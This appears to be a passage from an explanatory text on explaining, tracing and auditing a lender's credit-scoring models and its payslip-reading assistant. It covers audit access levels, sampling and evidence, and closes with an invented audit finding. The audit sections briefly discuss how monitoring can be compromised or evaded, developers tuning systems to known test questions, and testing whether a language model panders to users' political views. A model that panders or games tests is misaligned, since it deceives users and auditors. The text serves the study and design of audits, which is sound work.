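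Credit data provide some support for this view. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, compared models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. On loans in Taiwan, a traditional scorecard's AUC was 0.057 lower than that of a hybrid that added boosted trees to correct the scorecard's errors. The hybrid matched boosted trees alone, but the scorecard contributed at least 90% of its prediction for only 6.3% of the borrowers tested. In East African data on bank account ownership, predictions with a large opaque share were 18 percentage points more common for rural than for urban people. A hybrid can therefore give some groups worse explanations than others.

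Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. A larger benchmark does show a gap. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, chose 51 datasets and rated methods by Elo, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means an expected win in 91% of comparisons. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give these ratings in a report of October 2026:

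| Method | Default settings | Tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine (additive) | 1,192 | 1,254 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,184 | 1,411 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,361 | 1,400 |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | – |

After tuning, LightGBM leads the additive model by 156 Elo points, which implies that it would win about 71% of the time, but Elo doesn't measure the size of those wins. The leaderboard's "improvability" column, which measures how far each method's error is above the best on each dataset, suggests that the additive model's error is only about 4% higher than LightGBM's. An error rate of 9.0%, for example, would become about 9.4%, although the benchmark mostly uses other measures of error.

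The gap to the best foundation model is much larger, roughly 20%. A tabular foundation model learns from a huge number of other tables, often synthetic, and then predicts new cases from labelled examples without retraining. Rudin's claim therefore holds fairly well in comparisons with boosted trees, but much less well in comparisons with the newest models.

These ratings have two limits for a lender. TabArena splits its data at random and excludes tasks where time matters, whereas a lender trains on old loans and scores new applicants. The benchmark also trains eight copies of most models on different parts of the data and combines them, so a lender that wanted the published accuracy would have to trace all the copies.

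*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Its model predicts with a weighted average of past outcomes and shows the weights. Its accuracy on 55 datasets was within 0.2% of the original model's. The lender could see which past borrowers counted most, but an opaque network would still determine which borrowers were similar.

The lender has to run its own comparison. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found no stable ranking of interpretable methods on 79 classification datasets, and the datasets' measurable properties didn't reliably predict which method would win. The lender can also check how much of its boosted model is additive. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) adds up the effects an explanation gives for each feature and measures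 how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new cases. An additive model would probably do nearly as well if the sum reproduces those predictions almost perfectly. Otherwise, a list of separate feature effects may leave out much of what the model does.

There is no such choice for the assistant, because nobody can read the decision rule of a language model that can extract figures from varied payslips and draft letters. The realistic alternatives are to have clerks type in the figures or to give the language model less to decide.

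### What traceability costs

A trace that can settle a dispute over a loan decision contains the applicant's payslip, income and debts. But the GDPR requires the lender to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs that data.

As with the assistant's prompts, the lender can log only a hash of the payslip and keep the scan in a restricted store. After it deletes the scan, it can still use the hash to verify a copy that the applicant supplies, but a new scan of the same payslip has a different hash. Without the original file, nobody can check whether the assistant misread it. Plain hashes also give little protection to short values, because anyone with the log could hash every income up to €200,000 and find the match almost at once. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but the result is still personal data if the lender can link it to the applicant.

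Tiered retention deletes the most sensitive records first. The lender might keep scans for one year, and features, scores and model versions for six. After deleting the scans, it could still replay a decision but not check the income against the payslip. After six years it might keep only monthly counts, which could show a gap in refusal rates between branches but not explain any one refusal. The lender should suspend deletion for any file in dispute.

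If a past borrower successfully asks the lender to erase their loan from training set TS-2026-01, the dataset's hash will no longer match, and retraining may not reproduce model 14. If the lender had also hashed the 402,700 loans in blocks of 1,000, the 402 blocks without that loan would still match. The lender can log the date and legal ground of the deletion without keeping the borrower's data, but it can no longer check whether the loan contained an error or measure how much it influenced the model.

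Explanations can disclose data too. If a lender explains a decision by showing the applicant the most similar past borrowers, it reveals those borrowers' finances to a stranger. The lender can instead show applicants the average of at least 20 similar borrowers and let only authorised reviewers see the individual cases, but applicants then can't verify that any real borrower resembled the average.

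Trade secrets are harder to protect with an additive model, because showing its curves discloses the whole model. Even with boosted trees, each letter that tells an applicant what change would have led to approval reveals a point near the approval boundary, and a competitor or fraudster could collect many such letters. The lender can limit repeated queries and show the full model only to a court or supervisor. Applicants then have to rely on the court or supervisor to check anything beyond their own letter.

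Documents take more storage than numbers. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank's fraud detector that scores 4.2 million card payments a day on 87 features. At eight bytes per value, the inputs take up only about 2.9 gigabytes a day. If each of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications came with five megabytes of scans, they would take up 50 gigabytes a month, more than half as much as the fraud detector's inputs over the same period.

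Delay can matter more. The fraud detector has 200 milliseconds for each payment, and computing a counterfactual takes about 100 of them. A system with so little time can save the input and model version immediately and compute the explanation later. But this leaves no direct evidence of what the explanation would have been at the time, and it fails whenever replay fails, as it did for 6% of the lender's sample. Deterministic software also slows down each of the assistant's runs.

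### How people and scoring schemes weigh the criteria

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who had worked with AI in finance, including bank managers, developers, consultants and AI vendors. Between April and November 2025, each participant ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and explained their ranking. Two researchers coded the interviews independently and then merged their themes.

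Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites. Ease of understanding determined whether people would adopt a system, while cost and speed limited what was practical. A business team used to regression coefficients couldn't understand the SHAP charts one developer had shown them. Another participant was willing to lose some accuracy for a model that was easier to explain.

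The explanations are more informative than the ranks. Some participants ranked compliance low because they took it for granted, so a low rank didn't mean they would accept a breach. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and referrals, mostly in Europe, interviewed no one as a loan applicant, and did no statistical analysis of the ranks. The study helps explain how professionals reason, but it can't provide weights for a formula.

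The Explainability Solution Space does use weights. Mestre and colleagues apply it to five explanation methods for the fraud detector, rating each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They combine the ratings into a compliance score C, a user score U and a developer score D. Because the detector blocks payments automatically, they raise C by 15% and U by 10%, with a cap of 5. The total is

0.4C + 0.4U + 0.2D

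Rule extraction, which approximates the model with readable rules, gets the highest total (3.90), followed by SHAP (3.82) and counterfactuals (3.80). But rule extraction can't run within the 200-millisecond limit. Mestre and colleagues therefore recommend SHAP for every payment, counterfactuals for disputes and reviews, and rule extraction once a week for compliance reports.

Faithfulness also has little effect on the total because it counts only through the developer score and makes up a tenth of the result. If rule extraction's faithfulness rating fell from 4 to the minimum of 1, its total would still be 3.60, ahead of LIME's 3.56. The adjustments also affect the ranking, since counterfactuals would beat SHAP by 3.66 to 3.50 without the increases for compliance and users.

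Mestre and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves, from the literature and their own judgement, and used a representative system instead of a live one, although they call the report an empirical validation. The method made similar recommendations for an earlier case about employees leaving their jobs, which they see as support for it, but this is weak evidence because both cases used largely the same ratings and weights.

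### Setting minimum levels first

The interviews and the fraud example both suggest that some requirements should be limits, not items to trade against others. The lender can choose in four steps:

1. Set a minimum level for each criterion before seeing any results.
2. Discard every option that fails one.
3. Compare the remaining options on their measured values and costs.
4. Record the choice and the reason for it.

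Suppose the lender has three options and a churn limit of 4%. All the figures are invented for this comparison.

| | Single boosted model | Additive model | Average of 25 boosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 9.0% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Churn | 6% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Models to trace and replay | 1 | 1 | 25 |

The single boosted model fails because it would change 6% of decisions, and the limit is 4%. If the lender had set the limit after seeing the table, someone could have argued for 6% so that this model would pass.

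The additive model makes 50 more errors per 10,000 applications than the average of 25 models. The lender first has to check whether this gap could be due to chance. Suppose that, in 10,000 test cases, only the average is right in 175 and only the additive model in 125. The difference of 50 is about 2.9 standard errors (50/√300), so it is probably real. With the same proportions in 2,000 cases, it would be only 1.3 standard errors, and the lender would need more data.

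If a wrongly refused borrower costs the lender €1,000, a default costs €4,000, and the extra errors are split equally between the two, the additive model loses €125,000 more a month than the average of 25 models. If tracing and replaying the other 24 models costs €15,000 a month, the average is clearly cheaper. It also changes 150 fewer decisions at each update.

Requiring a readable rule could reverse the choice. If loan officers must be able to work out any applicant's exact score from a set of charts, only the additive model qualifies, and the requirement costs the lender the €125,000. The lender should then make sure that officers use the charts to make better decisions. If a letter with a tested change is enough, the average of 25 can also qualify.

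The lender should also look for options that aren't in the table, such as averaging the scores of 25 additive models. The result is another additive model, because the 25 curves for each feature average into one. Averaging would probably reduce churn below 3% while leaving one model file to replay and one set of charts to read, although the training records would still cover 25 runs.

A weighted total could have led the lender to choose the wrong option. Suppose the lender marks each option out of ten on each criterion, with weights of 50% for accuracy, 30% for traceability and 20% for stability.

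| | Accuracy | Traceability | Stability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single boosted model | 9 | 10 | 2 | 7.9 |
| Additive model | 5 | 10 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Average of 25 boosted models | 10 | 3 | 8 | 7.5 |

The single boosted model has the highest total although it breaks the churn limit, because its high marks for accuracy and traceability offset its mark of 2. With weights of 40%, 20% and 40%, the average of 25 models has the highest total instead. A total can still help to compare options that meet every minimum, if the lender also shows the separate marks and tries other reasonable weights.

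Evite and colleagues suggest that regulators could require firms to document how they balance accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding, and to justify that balance in advance. The lender should record the limits and when it set them, the results for every option, including those it rejected, who made the decision, and what would lead it to reconsider. At an average cost of €2,500 per error, the 24 extra models cover their cost only if they prevent at least six errors a month. If no option meets every minimum, the lender has to find another option or not use the system. If it lowers a minimum that the law doesn't fix, it should record who approved the change and why.

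## Collecting and judging evidence in an audit

The limits, test results and signatures in the lender's record of how it chose a model all come from the lender. In an audit, someone other than the builders examines whether the system meets stated criteria, so the auditor has to replace as many of the lender's statements as possible with direct evidence. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit doesn't guarantee accountability. A court, a regulator or the lender's board still has to understand and use the information the audit produces.

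### Fixing the scope and criteria

*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) adapts a procedure for auditing ordinary information systems, with phases for planning, fieldwork and reporting. During planning, the auditor maps the system's life cycle, from defining the task to deployment, and decides which stages to examine. The finished map uses colours to separate the stages the auditor examined, those left out as irrelevant and those with missing records, so a reader can see, for example, that the auditor did not examine the training data.

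"The credit-scoring system" is too vague a scope for the lender's audit. The auditor has to name the model version, the period and the branches, and say whether the audit includes the assistant and the officers' reviews. An audit of the tree model alone would miss every figure that the assistant misread. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole.

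The criteria come from the lender's requirements, and the auditor should write them down before seeing any results. But Benbouzid and colleagues warn that audits depend heavily on the audited organisation's own specifications, which may have blind spots. One remedy they describe is for the developers to argue in writing that the system is good enough, so that the auditor can challenge the argument's assumptions.

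The auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues think this is not enough, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. They recommend moving towards payment models in which auditors don't depend financially on the companies they audit.

### Obtaining access

What an auditor can measure depends on what the lender lets them see.

| Access | Explainability | Traceability | Stability |
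|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Reruns with the change that a letter names; deletion tests | Almost nothing | Repeated runs; changed inputs; churn, if both versions are available |
| Logs and documents | Comparison of letters with stored reasons | Completeness; retrieval time | Drift |
| Model internals | Reading an additive model's curves; randomising weights; probes | Hash of the model file; replay on the auditor's own computer | Bounds that hold for every allowed change |
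| Training pipeline | Whether training penalised the written reasoning | Lineage; rebuilding the model from its records | Churn between seeds; model multiplicity |

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call the first kind black-box access and full access to a model's internals white-box access. They call access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results "outside-the-box" access. One kind of access doesn't include another, so an auditor with all 800 trees may still not know which loans the lender trained them on.

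Casper and colleagues argue that queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every possible input. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. One of their examples is an audit of whether a language model panders to users' political views. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples in which the model doesn't seem to pander. An auditor who can also see the model's internal activity can test whether a classifier can predict the user's politics from it. If the classifier can't, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt to the user's politics, although a better classifier might still succeed.

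*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls queries the minimum for an informative audit because they provide concrete evidence about the particular system. The two positions are compatible, since queries can be necessary without being sufficient. According to the lender's documents, model 14 was live on all four servers, but test queries to each server would have shown that one was still running model 13.

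A company can give auditors deep access without revealing its secrets. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that run the auditor's analysis without letting anyone copy the model, and secure rooms on the company's premises. Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to be run on the real model and data. For the lender, this would also limit how many people see applicants' payslips.

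*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that outside researchers can often only query a system, while internal teams may have full access, and that competition is leading companies to restrict access further. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

| Level | Typical time and access | Can detect | Can miss |
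|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries, a few internal documents | Glaring gaps in safeguards or documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; some internals, logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; full internals, training data | Most concealment | Compromised monitoring; collusion |
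| 4, very high | Continuous; also hardware inspections | Deliberate deception | Completely new ways to evade checks |

In January 2026, they described level 1 as the peak of current practice and levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit at least $1 million. The lender's trees are much easier to audit because the lender can give the auditor the whole model in one file. But the assistant runs on a hosted model, and the lender can't grant access it doesn't have.

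If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could improve its result by withholding records.

### Drawing the sample

The auditor should draw the sample from a complete list of decisions, without the lender's help. To check that the list is complete, the auditor can compare the decision log with a record the scoring team doesn't control, such as the list of letters posted. A decision missing from the log can't be sampled, and the fault that kept it out may have caused other errors.

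Suppose the auditor tests 300 random decisions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean sample of n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an audit finds no failures in 300 sampled decisions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). At that rate, 100 of the lender's 10,000 decisions a month would fail. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 decisions without a failure. One failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

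Random samples often miss faults that affect small groups. Suppose 1% of files contain a handwritten payslip, and the assistant misreads the income in 30% of those. These errors affect only 0.3% of all files. A random sample of 300 files would include three handwritten payslips on average, and would have a 41% chance of containing no misread income.

The auditor should therefore add a targeted sample. A sample of ten files with handwritten payslips would include at least one error 97% of the time. A sample of 60 would also let the auditor estimate how common the errors are. If 18 of the 60 are wrong, the estimated rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 42%.

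When combining the two samples, the auditor needs to weight each by its group's share of the lender's files. If 240 other files contain no errors, the raw total is 18 errors in 300 files, or 6%. This is too high because files with handwritten payslips make up 20% of the combined sample but 1% of the lender's files. The weighted estimate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.3%, a twentieth of the raw figure. The report should give both the 0.3% and the 30%, since the overall rate doesn't show how high the error rate is for applicants with handwritten payslips.

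An auditor can use complaints, corrected files, recent updates and scores close to the cut-off to decide which groups to target. Complaints don't show how common a fault is, because many applicants never complain. The auditor should choose the groups before testing, because if many groups are tested, a few will look unusual by chance.

### Testing, and what each kind of evidence can establish

For each criterion, the evidence can range from a written policy to a test that the auditor designs and runs.

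| Evidence | Explainability | Traceability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | "Letters must give a tested reason" | "The system must log every decision" | "Churn must not exceed 3%" |
| Builder's test report | Pass rate on letters that the lender chose | Share of complete traces, as counted by the lender | Churn in a month that the lender chose |
| Auditor's own test | Reruns on letters that the auditor drew | Replay of decisions that the auditor names without notice | Both versions run on files that the auditor drew |

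A policy document shows that the lender adopted a rule, and perhaps who is responsible for it, but not that anyone follows it. A builder's test report can show that a named version passed a stated test on particular files, if the auditor trusts the builder. Auditors who run their own test don't need to trust the builder, but their result applies only to the version and period tested and is subject to sampling error.

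The auditor can also repeat the builder's test. This can expose an invented or cherry-picked result, but it does not correct a badly designed test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for AI agents that has the same limit. An institution first describes its agent from its own documents and settings, then tests it, and finally has a qualified outsider run the same testing tool. Benbouzid and colleagues let auditors add their own tests where the developers' tests seem poorly thought out, although this makes audits harder to compare.

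When the evidence conflicts, records of what happened should outweigh statements of what was supposed to happen. Suppose the lender's policy requires an officer to review every letter, but the log shows officers approving each one within four seconds. Hsu and colleagues would treat an agent reviewed this way as working with less supervision than the policy requires. They also suggest adding harmless but clearly wrong proposals to the queue, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

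### Signs of weak evidence

A test report is weak evidence if the builder chose the test after seeing the results. Suppose a faulty system has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the builder tries ten independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one pass to show the auditor. The auditor should compare the dates of the test plan and the first results, and ask for every test the builder ran, including the ones it abandoned.

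An explanation may also describe a different model from the one that made the decision, such as an earlier version or a simplified copy. SHAP values should add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the average prediction, which the auditor can check quickly. If the deployed model predicts 20% and the average is 8%, but the attributions on file total 9 percentage points instead of 12, something is wrong with the model, the reference group or the calculation. A correct total doesn't prove that the explanation is right, and explanations supplied by the audited party can mislead, so the auditor should compute some independently.

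Logs without a replay establish only that the software wrote entries, and some of the lender's entries named the wrong model.

A threshold with no stated reason is also suspect, especially if it was set after the measurement it is used to judge. An example is a churn limit that first appears a week after a new version's churn was measured just below it.

### What pilots and schemes have found

The white paper *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022), organised by Germany's information-security office (BSI), the TÜV association of testing bodies and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI, rates how well auditors could check different qualities of AI systems. Traceability was among the easiest to check, because established audit methods largely apply to it. Robustness and interpretability were among the hardest. The ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, were rough estimates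 based on experience and intuition, and each was the highest across the ten talks at a 2021 workshop. They therefore describe the best case at the time and provide little information about typical systems or methods developed since.

Benbouzid and colleagues, whose team included researchers from Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich, tried their procedure on two systems. The first recommends settings for a complex safety component, and an engineer chooses one. The system was close to market, but the auditors couldn't obtain the actual data or all the models used in development, because some were no longer accessible. Nobody logged which settings the engineers chose, so the auditors couldn't tell whether the engineers relied on the system too much. The auditors recommended logging these choices and, in trial runs, shuffling the ranked list to see whether engineers still picked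 the top item. They also asked for documented thresholds for acceptable performance.

The second system was the vision module of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with tasks such as rehabilitation exercises and stops if it detects pain in a patient's face. The project was too new for a full audit because its data and model management had not yet produced enough records, but the auditors could still advise which records to start keeping. The two pilots suggest that an auditor should be involved early, before records disappear, and should check what exists before agreeing to a scope. The pilots are weaker evidence that the procedure finds faults in a model's behaviour, since most of the findings concerned documents and logs. The auditors were also not fully independent, because GARMI comes from a TUM institute where one of them worked.

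*AI Assessment in Practice* (Forster, Schilling and colleagues, SAIA symposium, 2024) describes a certification scheme developed with the certification company CertX from 38 standards, laws and guidelines. The scheme sets objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance", which can be a process, a document or a technical test. Transparency has 29 objectives and 53 means, and reliability has 36 objectives and 105 means.

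The scheme usefully links broad requirements to specific methods, but the number of means is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. One objective requires the applicant to identify methods that meet the system's explainability needs, and one of its means is to document those methods. The lender could document them without showing that any explanation is correct. A certificate should therefore state which objectives the certifier tested and which it checked only by reading documents. Forster and colleagues tried their workflow on two image-recognition systems, one for skin lesions and one for vehicles on construction sites, but they do not report how either system performed. Methods for language models had not yet been added.

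Published audits from 2025 and 2026 are mostly shallow. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of leading AI companies rely on public information and products, and only some very recent ones reach level 1. The contracts are usually confidential, and sometimes the assessor's name is too. Facchini's two audits of GPT-4.1 illustrate what queries can achieve. They detected a change in the model's behaviour but not its cause.

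Successful audits may also leave little public record. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that after a thorough audit before release, the builder often corrects the faults before anyone else hears of them. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often audits work.

### One score or separate measures

An auditor has to decide whether to combine the results. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes a single "explainability debt" score, the share of decisions for which no available explanation reaches a minimum quality. The quality of an explanation is

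0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is the share of the prediction that the eight largest SHAP values account for. Agreement is how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the features, and stability is how little the explanations of comparable decisions change from week to week. The minimum quality is 0.75.

An explanation with full marks for coverage and agreement scores 0.8, so it passes even if its stability is zero. None of the score's three parts tests faithfulness by changing a feature and rerunning the model. A system could therefore have no explainability debt and still send out letters that give wrong reasons.

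Pathak applied the score to a fraud detector that handles 50,000 transactions a day, using a weekly sample of 500, of which 60% were random and 40% came from transactions above $10,000. On the day of a regulatory audit, the overall score was 0.23, but the score for the large transactions was 0.62. This is a good reason to sample important groups separately and not to rely on one overall number.

Several of the reported figures contradict one another. The score rose from 0.11 in week 1 to 0.23 in week 52, which is 0.0024 a week, but Pathak reports a trend of 0.008. The audit day is said to have confirmed a forecast that the score would breach its limit, but 0.23 is below the limit of 0.25. Pathak also attributes 0.18 of the 0.23 to large transactions, which make up 12% of all transactions and so can't contribute more than 0.12 to a share of all decisions. The extra sampling doesn't explain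 this either, because large transactions would make up about 47% of the sample, and 62% of that is 0.29, more than the whole score. An auditor would need the raw data before relying on the claim that the breach was predictable six months ahead.

Hsu and colleagues take the opposite approach in Agent Reliability Profiles, a working draft from September 2026. A profile specifies how independently an agent may act, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls apply to it. Test results stay separate, and each critical result must meet a minimum. If the agent falls below any minimum, the institution can't issue the profile, however good the average is.

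A profile's headline evidence level is that of its weakest evidence, because good evidence about a system's actions can't make up for weak evidence about its controls. Suppose an outsider has tested which actions the lender's assistant can take, but only the lender's own documents describe its controls. The headline level is then "asserted", the lowest level. A profile also lists the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model version.

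The separate measures suit an audit better than a single score because the reader can see which requirement failed. But the profiles are a proposal with no pilot results, and they leave out explainability. A profile could record that the assistant may copy figures but not send letters, and the lender would still have to test the letters separately. A single score is easier to follow over time, so the lender could use one internally as an early warning, as long as the audit result doesn't depend on it.

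### The builder's reply and the report

Before publication, the auditor should send the lender a draft with enough detail to check each failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. If the lender shows that the auditor replayed a decision with the wrong file, the auditor should rerun it and correct the result. If the lender only considers a failure unimportant, the report can include that view beside the finding. If the lender repairs a fault during the audit, the report should still include the fault and the date of the repair, because the fault affected real applicants.

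Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to cover the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

### The finding on the lender

This finding is an invention, like the lender.

**Scope and access.** The audit covers the 30,000 credit decisions that model 14 made from April to June 2026, along with the refusal letters and the assistant's reading of payslips. The auditor had access to the tree model, the decision logs and the training records. The auditor could only query the assistant and read the lender's logs of it, so couldn't confirm which model the provider had served.

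| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 98% of letters name a change that reverses the decision | Auditor reran 313 random letters; one failed | Met; failure rate probably below 1.5% |
| Officers catch 15 percentage points more planted errors with the explanation | Lender's own trial: gain of 15 points, interval 5 to 25 | Not established |
| Churn of at most 3% | Auditor ran models 13 and 14 on all 10,000 June applications; 270 decisions differed | Met, at 2.7% |
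| Every sampled decision replays to the same score | Auditor replayed 300 random decisions; all matched | Met; up to 1% of other decisions might not replay |

**A fault outside the requirements.** The lender has set no limit on misread payslips. In the 300 random files, every income matched the payslip. The auditor also drew a sample of 60 from the 300 files that had handwritten payslips, and in 18 of the 60 the assistant had recorded the wrong income. With the correct income, model 14 would have made the opposite decision in five of the 18. The letter and replay tests could not reveal this fault, because both start from the income that the model received.

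The lender replied to the auditor's draft, which listed 20 misread payslips. It showed that two applicants had later replaced their payslips and that the assistant had read the originals correctly. The auditor checked both files and removed them from the count. The lender also argued that handwritten payslips are too rare to matter. The auditor disagreed, having estimated from the sample that there were roughly 60 to 130 wrong incomes in three months.

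**Required action** The lender should have a clerk read all handwritten payslips, recheck the 300 from this period and reconsider any decision that a corrected reading would change. It should set a limit for misread incomes, with separate figures for printed and handwritten payslips. It should either repeat the officer trial with enough officers to test for a 15-point gain or stop claiming that gain.

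The results for letters, churn and replay are valid only until the lender replaces model 14 or changes its cut-off. The payslip result is valid only until the provider changes the assistant's model, and the lender must rerun the 60 handwritten files every month to detect such a change.
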